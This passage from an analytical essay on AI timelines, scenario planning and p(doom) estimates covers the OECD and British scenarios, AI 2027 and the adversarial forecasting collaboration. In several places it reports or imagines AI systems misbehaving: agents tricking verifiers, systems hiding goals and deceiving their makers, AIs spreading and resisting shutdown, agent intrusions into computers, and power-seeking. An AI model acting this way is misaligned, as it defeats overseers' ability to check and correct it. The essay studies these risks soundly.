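The new median is 2044, the year by which the original forecast gave a 75% probability of arrival. In 2026 the median was eight years away, and after eight years of waiting it is ten years away. This follows from the long tail of the original curve, even though it looks like the forecaster keeps making excuses.

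A single early year without the event changes the forecast much less. If only 2027 passes without it, the forecaster rules out 3% of the probability and the median moves about four months later.

Kokotajlo's curve from the essay provides real numbers for the same calculation. Ord reads it as a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. If the current term ends in January 2029 without the event, dividing each remaining figure by 0.72 gives 49% for the next term, 18% for the following one and 33% for everything later. The median moves from 2030 to early 2033, which a journalist will probably report as a retreat from the original forecast.

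An uneventful year should still lower a reader's trust in some forecasters more than others. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2034 while the other gives 90%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the first gave that outcome a 50% chance and the second gave it 10%, so the reader should now trust the first five times as much as the second. A forecaster would also usually learn much more from eight years of test results, investment and new methods than from the fact that AI had not yet arrived, and that evidence could move her median in either direction.

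None of this helps a forecaster who has published only a single year. Ord says most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

### Whether the curve is too precise

Some critics think even a wide curve is too precise. It implies a 28% chance of arrival during one presidential term, and the forecaster would struggle to explain why the figure isn't 22% or 35%. These critics would replace the single probability with a range, which philosophers call an *imprecise probability*.

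A commenter called Anthony defends this position in a discussion titled *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*. He objects to precise distributions, but worries that people will think he means no outcome can be called more likely than another. Someone with imprecise beliefs can still reject a median of 2060 as too late, given how fast AI has been improving. But if she finds no reason to prefer 2040 or 2050, she keeps both as possible medians, along with everything between them. Someone replied that a range of probabilities isn't a probability, just as a range of numbers isn't a number, and that Anthony was unwilling even to state a median.

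The difference can affect decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $10 million if transformative AI arrived by 2030, so it is worth buying if the chance of that is above 10%. Someone whose range runs from 15% to 40% should buy it, since the whole range is above 10%. If her range runs from 5% to 40%, it falls on both sides of 10%, and she needs another rule, such as preferring caution. A forecaster with a single figure of 20% always gets an answer, but the critic would say that it rests on a number she made up.

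Ord's approach can answer part of Anthony's criticism. A forecaster who can't decide between medians of 2040 and 2050 can average the two curves and publish the wider result, although weighting them equally is another precise choice with little justification. But ranges are awkward to score. If someone says "10% to 40%" and the event happens, the Brier score is anywhere from 0.81 to 0.36. A sensible compromise is to publish one curve for scoring and say how far its numbers could move before the forecaster would object.

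### What people hear in words such as "likely"

Forecasters could avoid false precision by using words, but people read very different numbers into the same word. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

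The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from the panel's reports on members of the public in 24 countries. People generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Their readings were more accurate when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase.

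This is a problem for anyone putting a timeline into ordinary language. One reader told Ord that his friends would never follow a probability distribution and asked what to tell them. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That is much better than a single year, but "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 30%, and Kent's colleagues disagreed about words like "probably". Ord could state his own curve in one sentence with numbers: a 20% chance of arrival within five years, a 50% chance by 2038, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

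He has also said that the best short summary is "we don't know". That is a fair correction to people who announce a date, but it leaves out most of the distribution, including the one-in-five chance that ought to worry a government now.

### Planning for an early arrival and a late one

Ord expects some ministers to take "we don't know" to mean they can believe whatever suits them. He compares them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If some experts think it could erupt within a year and others expect ten years or more, the mayor can't simply choose to believe the second group. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

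He recommends giving the early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments do far too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may have gone too far the other way, by betting on an early arrival instead of hedging against one.

Ord uses simple arithmetic to argue for slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord sees a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first. The book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the quick alternative. If the probability that AI arrives too soon is *p*, the slow project has to be 1/(1 − *p*) times as valuable as the quick one. At 50% it has to be twice as valuable, and at 80% five times. A large disagreement about timelines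 can therefore make fairly little difference to someone whose best slow project is ten times as valuable as any quick one. Ord's example of such a project is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined.

The reader who saw a 50% chance of AI research being fully automated within five years still thought most people should focus on early arrival, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, today's world is easier to plan for than that of 2040, and much of the work would remain useful if AI came late. Another reader was less sure that this focus is harmless, since companies such as Anthropic can cite early arrival as a reason to build the most advanced systems themselves before someone less careful does.

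If transformative AI arrives late, plans will need to be different as well as slower. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and China may make far better chips. Ord concludes that people should be wary of plans that depend on who is in charge today, and of giving up their principles to please those in charge. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) summarises Ord's advice that each person can specialise in one period so long as somebody is working on the others. He also reports Ord's warning against choosing a project mainly to avoid feeling foolish if AI makes it obsolete, since a project that becomes obsolete may still have been the best bet.

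Governments can't put off all action until the forecasts narrow. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, called their difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on early, limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a risk may arrive before they are ready, or when it is too late to reduce it. Ord leans towards acting early, because he expects the uncertainty about timing to last until transformative AI is nearly here, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

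The safety report describes a partial solution, in which companies or governments decide in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. The mayor's evacuation plan works this way, since nobody has to leave town until the ground starts to shake. Such a plan is useful only if the warning comes early enough. Some safeguards can take effect within days of an alarming test result, but a law that takes two years to pass has to be under way before the evidence arrives. Ord's distribution gives about a 10% chance that even three years would be too long to wait.

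## Scenarios without probabilities, and with them

A minister deciding how many radiologists to train needs to picture what a hospital would be like if transformative AI arrived in 2029, and if it arrived in 2060. She can't get that from a probability for each year. Scenario planners write several contrasting accounts of the future, then check whether a plan would work in all of them. Most planners refuse to say which account is the most likely.

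### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, studied war between two nuclear powers, which nobody had ever fought. He wrote step-by-step accounts of how such a war might begin, spread and end, so that officials could see where they would have to make decisions. He called these accounts "scenarios", a word he borrowed from the film business. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener applied the technique to society as a whole.

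The oil company Shell turned it into a planning method. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. His first scenarios combined the obvious uncertainties, and managers learned from them only that the future was uncertain, which they already knew. Wack then began to separate what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which people downstream can be sure of high water within days. He saw something similar in the oil market of the early 1970s. Demand was rising, America had little spare capacity left, and some exporters already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump faster. He told Shell's managers to prepare for a sharp price rise. In late 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and the price roughly quadrupled within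 months.

Wack believed the scenarios helped Shell react faster than its competitors. This is his own account of his most successful case, and companies seldom write about scenarios that misled them.

The procedure is now fairly standard. Planners list the factors that could change the outcome and pick those that are important and uncertain. Important factors that are fairly certain, such as an ageing population, go into every scenario. Planners then choose two extremes for each uncertain factor and combine them, so five factors yield 2^5, or 32, possible futures. They discard the combinations that make no sense, write a coherent scenario for a few of the rest, and test their plans against every scenario.

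### Four levels of ability

The OECD's exercise, published in February 2026, mainly varies how capable AI will be in mid-2030. Hobbs and colleagues describe four trajectories using the OECD's nine capability indicators, which run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
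| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Acting as a robot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If progress stalls, the best AI systems of 2030 have much the same abilities as those of 2025, in better products. They can do tasks that take people hours, but people must write detailed instructions and check the results. If progress slows, they are useful assistants for well-defined jobs that take hours or days. If it continues, they can finish many professional jobs that would take a person a month, provided the work is entirely digital, and people mostly set the direction and limits. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at nearly every mental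 task and revise their own strategy as circumstances change, though most robots still lag behind human workers.

Each of the four trajectories has a historical precedent. Airliners stopped getting faster after about 1960, antibiotic discoveries dwindled once researchers had found the easy ones, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell at an increasing rate after 2000. These precedents don't help predict which trajectory AI will follow.

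Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated METR's time horizons. For software, they started from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and used a doubling time of seven months.

| Trajectory | Assumption | Software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 24 days |
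| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

These are 24-hour days, so 24 of them are 576 hours of labour, or more than three months of full-time work. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% in the last row is "relatively arbitrary". AI would reach the top trajectory in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, and in 2034 if each took 3% less.

Part of this is already out of date. In the month the OECD published its paper, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, three times what the stalled trajectory allows for mid-2030. Even the lower end of METR's interval, 5 hours, is above that limit. The central estimate is also above the accelerating trajectory, which would not have reached 12 hours until late 2026, or that summer if we start from METR's revised figure for GPT-5. The lower end would fit the trajectory in which progress continues without accelerating.

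A stall is still possible, but it would now begin from a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this with the example of rapid progress through 2027 followed by a plateau. A planner who uses their scenarios today should therefore raise the lowest trajectory to the level of late 2026, at least for software. METR's software tasks provide little evidence about memory, social skills or robots, where the lower scores may still prove right.

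### Five futures for Britain

Two countries with equally capable AI could have very different unemployment rates. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, therefore treats capability as only one of six uncertainties. The others are access to the best models, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation.

The office made its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties gave 32 combinations, of which 13 passed a check for coherence, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In June 2026 the office published a new set, which now treats job displacement separately from adoption because a company can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone.

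| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores range from the lowest to the highest level the office considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

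The scenarios use only three levels of capability. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI writes nearly all code and finishes easily checked tasks that would take an experienced person days, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most mental tasks and could do most of a remote worker's job. In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029. These systems acquired hidden goals in training, and they control critical systems because governments racing one another dismissed warnings.

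The best argument for the method is a pair of scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, in which AI has the same abilities but the economic results differ. Even with a perfect forecast of those abilities, the Treasury would not know which of the two to budget for. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing keep people involved in most tasks, so real wages rise and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Profits flow to two American companies, British consumers spend less, and the economy grows more slowly despite the better technology.

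#### What changed after 2023

The office replaced an earlier scenario, AI Disappoints, with Slow Burn because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest abilities take longer to arrive. AI Wild West became Open Frontier, and the office lowered its capability score from 3 to 1 to make it about slower progress. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, and the office raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because AI cannot displace workers on the scale the scenario describes unless most firms use it. The office also merged two scenarios about dangerous AI into Take-Off, which made room for a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth.

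No scenario in the new set has AI stuck at its current level, although the OECD had considered that plausible four months earlier. By November 2026, the slowest British scenario, Slow Burn, was also starting to look too slow. AI was already writing more than 90% of new code at Anthropic and, according to METR, speeding up the company's research without fully automating it. Slow Burn describes both for 2030. Anthropic is not typical of the economy, but if progress slows only after 2028, as Slow Burn assumes, AI now seems likely to be more capable by 2030 than the scenario describes.

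Take-Off, the fastest scenario, may also be too slow. It begins in 2029, but in the AI Futures Project's November update, every author expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A department that treats Take-Off as the extreme case is preparing for slower progress than those forecasters expect.

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers fit several of the scenarios. In Open Frontier, operators sometimes lose control of AI systems that then spread and resist shutdown. In Augmented Growth, dangerous accidents push companies and governments into making AI safer. In Take-Off, incidents look isolated and the fixes appear to work. We can't tell from the intrusions alone which scenario we are in, and we would learn more from what developers and governments do about them.

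#### Testing a policy

Suppose a department plans to retrain redundant accountants as auditors of AI systems. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, a limited number of such jobs exist, so a small programme would work. In Augmented Growth, the programme could be much larger because many new jobs involve overseeing AI. In Transformation Economy, it would mostly fail because the new jobs require manual skill or a human presence. In Take-Off, people approve decisions they hardly understand, so an auditor's approval would provide little assurance. The department might start small and write the contracts so that it can move training places from auditing to social care.

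The Government Office for Science leaves British government action out of all five stories, so that officials can add their own policies and compare the results. It also suggests working backwards from a preferred future to the steps that would lead there, and asking how a sudden shock would change each story.

### Speed and concentration

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. It sorts them mainly by whether progress is gradual or becomes fast because AI automates AI research, and by whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The scenarios begin in mid-2025, and the two gradual ones described here run to about 2029.

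In the scenario called Plateau, developers run out of high-quality text. They train AI agents with *verifiers*, programs that check whether a task, such as placing an online order, is complete. The agents learn to trick the verifiers instead of mastering the tasks, and every new field needs its own verifier. Investors lose patience. By late 2026 progress has largely levelled off, and companies focus on smaller models that run on phones.

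In the Plateau scenario, the leading company gambles in 2027 on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. The scenario has two endings. In one, the new agent is only slightly better, technology shares crash, and people go on using AI as an ordinary tool. In the other, the gamble succeeds. A competitor soon gives away a model that is nearly as good, outsiders remove its safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use it to attack shops, delivery networks and local councils.

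CFG was broadly right that coding agents would be routine by mid-2026. It was also right about the cheating, as METR's trouble in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol showed, but it overestimated how much the cheating would slow developers down. The record on Epoch's index kept rising steadily, and funding did not run out. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of $725 billion that year, 77% more than the year before.

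In Big AI, another of CFG's scenarios, agents carry out long workflows in programming, finance and drug discovery but make enough mistakes to need human partners. Access to computing decides who leads, so a few American companies pull ahead and China falls behind for lack of chips. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive growth at the expense of human workers, and in the other, companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. Agents did still need human partners in 2026, even at Anthropic. The prediction about China was less accurate. The Government Office for Science agrees that America has far more computing, but describes China as the leader in models that anyone can download.

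### One path in detail

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a single story, often month by month, that branches only near the end. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps build the next. China steals one in early 2027. By that autumn the newest agent does AI research better than any human and has goals of its own, which it hides. When evidence of this leaks, the company and the government have to decide whether to keep racing China. In one ending they do, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down and switch to models they can oversee, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

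The British and OECD scenarios come with warnings that they are not predictions. By contrast, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote of AI 2027 that "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and called the story their best guess. US Vice President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Many journalists treated 2027 as the forecast, and the authors later added a note that it had been only their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The note was fair, but the title made this misunderstanding predictable.

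The detail is useful because people can check it. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its story with the events of 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. For example, it had expected AI to score 85% on a well-known programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score that summer was about 75%. At that pace, the 29 months from publication to September 2027 would become about 45, and the events predicted for that September would move to the beginning of 2029.

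Later evidence fit the scenario better. In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's search for better methods 50% faster in early 2026 and about twice as fast by the end of that year. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is close to the year-end figure. The comparison is rough because METR measured the models' overall scores, while the scenario's figures cover only the search for better methods.

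These grades are limited because the authors graded their own predictions, and vague predictions are easier to pass than numerical ones. More importantly, the story is famous for what happens after AI takes over the research, when it deceives its makers and two governments race each other towards disaster. Good grades for predicting the speed of progress in 2025 and 2026 are barely evidence about those later events.

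### Why detail persuades

A scenario becomes less probable with every event its author adds, because all the events have to happen. Suppose a scenario has ten events, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8^10, or 11%. An eleventh event with the same chance lowers it to 9%, although a reader may well find the longer version more convincing because it explains how one event leads to the next.

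The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the *conjunction fallacy* in 1983. They had tested for it among professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second estimate should have been lower, since a break after an invasion is only one way a break could happen. Instead, it averaged 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the forecasters apparently judged how coherent the story was.

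The fallacy is a reason to distrust the feeling that *AI 2027* is likely, but it doesn't show that the danger is remote. Every detailed path is improbable, including one in which AI progress stalls after a particular series of setbacks. Even if China stole nothing and a different company led, AI could still take over its own development and escape control. Readers can better judge how worried to be by estimating the chance of that broader outcome, however it comes about.

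Details can still improve thinking. An author who has to say what happens in March and what follows in April will notice gaps that a vaguer writer would miss, and critics can point to the exact step they reject.

### Whether to attach probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to their trajectories because they thought the uncertainty was too great. The Government Office for Science treated likelihoods as out of scope, arguing that scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, which calculating probabilities cannot resolve.

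There are good practical reasons for leaving probabilities out. If the office had given Take-Off a 5% chance, a busy department would probably have skipped it. Wack's managers needed to imagine expensive oil precisely because they thought it unlikely. The British scenarios also can't be assigned probabilities as they stand, because they overlap. The office expects the real future to combine elements of several, or to move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

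But readers will assign their own probabilities to the scenarios, often without noticing. When Britain's health department adapted them, it treated advanced AI as a given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It may well have been right to drop the two slow scenarios, but that was a judgement about likelihood, and nobody had to give and defend a probability. Another department could just as easily keep Slow Burn, the scenario that would disturb its existing plans least.

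Counting scenarios is no better. An official who is pleased that a plan works in four futures out of five is treating all five as equally likely. The office wrote two stories about slower progress, two about continued progress and one about take-off, so the official is in effect giving those outcomes chances of 40%, 40% and 20%. A second take-off story would have changed these figures even though nothing about AI would be different.

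Scenarios without numerical probabilities can still give readers a rough distribution. For example, the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted described performance levels in 2030 that matched slower or continued progress, while regarding a wide range of outcomes as plausible.

In the first round of its expert panel, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities for three scenarios of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cancer treatments. The moderate scenario lies in between. The experts judged which scenario the world would most closely resemble, so the options covered every possible future and did not overlap. Even a world with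 superb AI programmers and mediocre AI novelists would have to be assigned to one of the three.

The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose slow progress, 23% to choose rapid progress, and so about half to choose moderate progress. These are predictions of how the panel would answer rather than direct probabilities of each scenario, which is the problem titotal identified. They also date from 2025, and the same panel has since underestimated AI's performance on several tests.

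Even rough figures like these can help with a decision. Suppose a government can afford either a retraining programme or insurance for lost wages, with these net benefits in billions of pounds:

| Progress by 2030 | Retraining | Wage insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 3 |
| Rapid | −2 | 5 |

An official without probabilities could choose the option she would regret least. If progress is rapid, retraining leaves the country £7 billion worse off than insurance would have. If progress is slow, insurance leaves it £3 billion worse off than retraining would have. She therefore buys the insurance. The problem with this rule is that she would buy it even if the chance of rapid progress were one in a million.

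With probabilities, insurance is the better choice when

7 × *P*(rapid) > 3 × *P*(slow)

so rapid progress has to be more than 43% as likely as slow progress. The panel's figures make it 82% as likely. If the true chance of rapid progress were only 13% and the chance of slow progress were still 28%, insurance would remain slightly better. The official doesn't need precise probabilities, but she does need to know which side of 43% she is on, and no number of well-written stories will tell her.

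The International AI Safety Report still gives a range of scenarios. Its 2026 edition considers it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI speeds up AI research. This is nearly the OECD's range, but the two documents are not independent. The OECD presents its paper as a contribution to the safety report, members of the report's writing team advised on the paper, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the experts interviewed for it. Hamish Hobbs, the paper's lead author, later advised on the British scenarios as well. The similar range of futures in all three documents therefore comes partly from the same people.

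## Probabilities of catastrophe

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI kills almost everyone. Any single detailed path to that outcome is improbable, but people in the field also estimate how likely AI is to end in disaster by any path. They call a person's estimate their *p(doom)*, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes as shorthand for a best guess.

A p(doom) is a degree of belief about an event that can happen at most once. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, we can check whether it rains on about one in ten such days, but there is no comparable set of cases for human extinction. Some statisticians reserve the word "probability" for events that repeat. That rule would also forbid probabilities for next year's election or one patient's operation, which people need in order to make decisions. Nobody can build a track record of predicting extinctions,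 though, as superforecasters did with political events that each happened only once.

Betting odds, the usual measure of a degree of belief, work badly for human extinction because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. Comparing extinction with an event of known probability is easier. If someone thinks AI is exactly as likely to cause extinction as she is to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten, her p(doom) is 10%. She may still struggle to explain why she chose a bag of ten balls rather than thirty, which would make her p(doom) about 3%.

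### What counts as doom, and by when

Some people who give a probability of catastrophe mean that every human dies. Others include the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which people live comfortably but machines make all the important decisions. Calling an outcome a catastrophe also involves a value judgement. The computer scientist Richard Sutton rejects the possibility of an existential catastrophe from AI because he does not consider human extinction necessarily bad, according to a note in a copy of Wikipedia's list of p(doom) figures on the Sizzltek wiki. We therefore can't infer from his answer how likely he thinks extinction is.

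The period a forecast covers matters as much. If the chance of extinction is 10% over the next ten years and the danger continues at the same rate, the total chance by the end of 2100 is 1 − 0.9^7.4, or 54%. But someone who thinks the danger lies mainly in the first few years of superintelligence, and that a world which gets through them will be fairly safe, could consistently say 10% for the next ten years and 15% by 2100.

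Many figures also depend on a condition. A forecaster may give a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, but a lower chance overall. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, made a conditional forecast without a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it "without more robust alignment", meaning better ways to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

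### One estimate and its reception

That same week, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

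Coxon's statement covers about the next four years, and Hubinger's covers the next ten. Coxon said "could", which fits almost any probability, and Hubinger gave only a lower limit, which fits both 11% and 60%. Mekelberg, a professor of international relations writing in Arab News, reported Hubinger's figure as simply 10%. In a follow-up quoted in Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

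Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and Axios found that many people took it for either a blunder or a calculated advertisement. Others took it as a warning. Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited it in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI. Within an AI lab, 10% can express enormous uncertainty, but Axios points out that hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

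The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the number itself, arguing that most people who hear 10% from the head of a safety team assume it is an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting extinctions by AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thought Hubinger must be referring to a narrow class of AI agents that companies equip with hacking tools and leave unsupervised for days. He thought the companies could stop building these while giving up almost nothing. Hubinger's follow-up shows that he was talking about something else, though Newport's suggestion may be good advice about the intrusions of 2026.

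### The figures side by side

| Who | When | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Quoted in September 2026 | Human extinction | None quoted | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None quoted | 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Quoted in September 2026 | "Doom" | None quoted | 99.99% |
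| Yann LeCun | October 2026 | Human extinction | None quoted | "Zero concerns" |
| Median AI researcher | 2022 | Extinction or similarly severe outcome | None quoted | 5% |
| Median AI expert in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Median superforecaster in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |

Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who studies AI safety, and LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, runs AMI Labs. LeCun's "zero concerns" comes from the headline of an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He has also called p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", a comparison that gives no probability for either.

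Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go really, really badly, which could happen without human extinction. He may well think extinction less likely than Hubinger does, although Axios presents his figure as an echo of Hubinger's estimate. Forecasters who give high figures aren't always pessimistic about the research, either. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira reports that Alex Turner gives 25% while believing that technical work on alignment is going better than expected.

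Hinton has little confidence in any of these numbers. He told CNN, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

The researchers' answers support him. The 5% in the table is the median for AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe. The median rose to 10% when the 2022 survey asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI and this causing such an outcome, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Describing a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman tested.

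### Why experts and superforecasters stayed apart

The two groups in the 2022 tournament disagreed on most questions, but Hadshar notes that they were furthest apart on AI. After four months of argument, the experts' median probability of extinction by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Answers also varied widely within each group. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that the middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from practically zero to 1%.

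To find out why, the organisers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused even these small changes.

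The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, so lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. Misunderstanding doesn't explain it either, because each group could summarise the other's case well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

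The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the harm comes this century, although the thousand-year question also counts outcomes much milder than extinction.

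These answers came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to mammoths and other large animals after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly once something cleverer existed. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results thought their position might require such arguments, because someone who predicts a break with all precedent has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to history. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, even when people have to make them.

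Participants looked for questions, resolving by 2030, whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between typical members of the two groups by about 1.2 points. Sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory, so the intrusions of 2026 ought to have moved them somewhat, although breaking into a company's computers is much easier than avoiding shutdown by that company.

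The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and staff at the project's funder helped find the worried ones. The study is better evidence of why people disagree than of how common the disagreement is.

### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters can calculate a p(doom) from several smaller estimates instead of guessing a single number. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

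| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI that plans strategically and surpasses people at important tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
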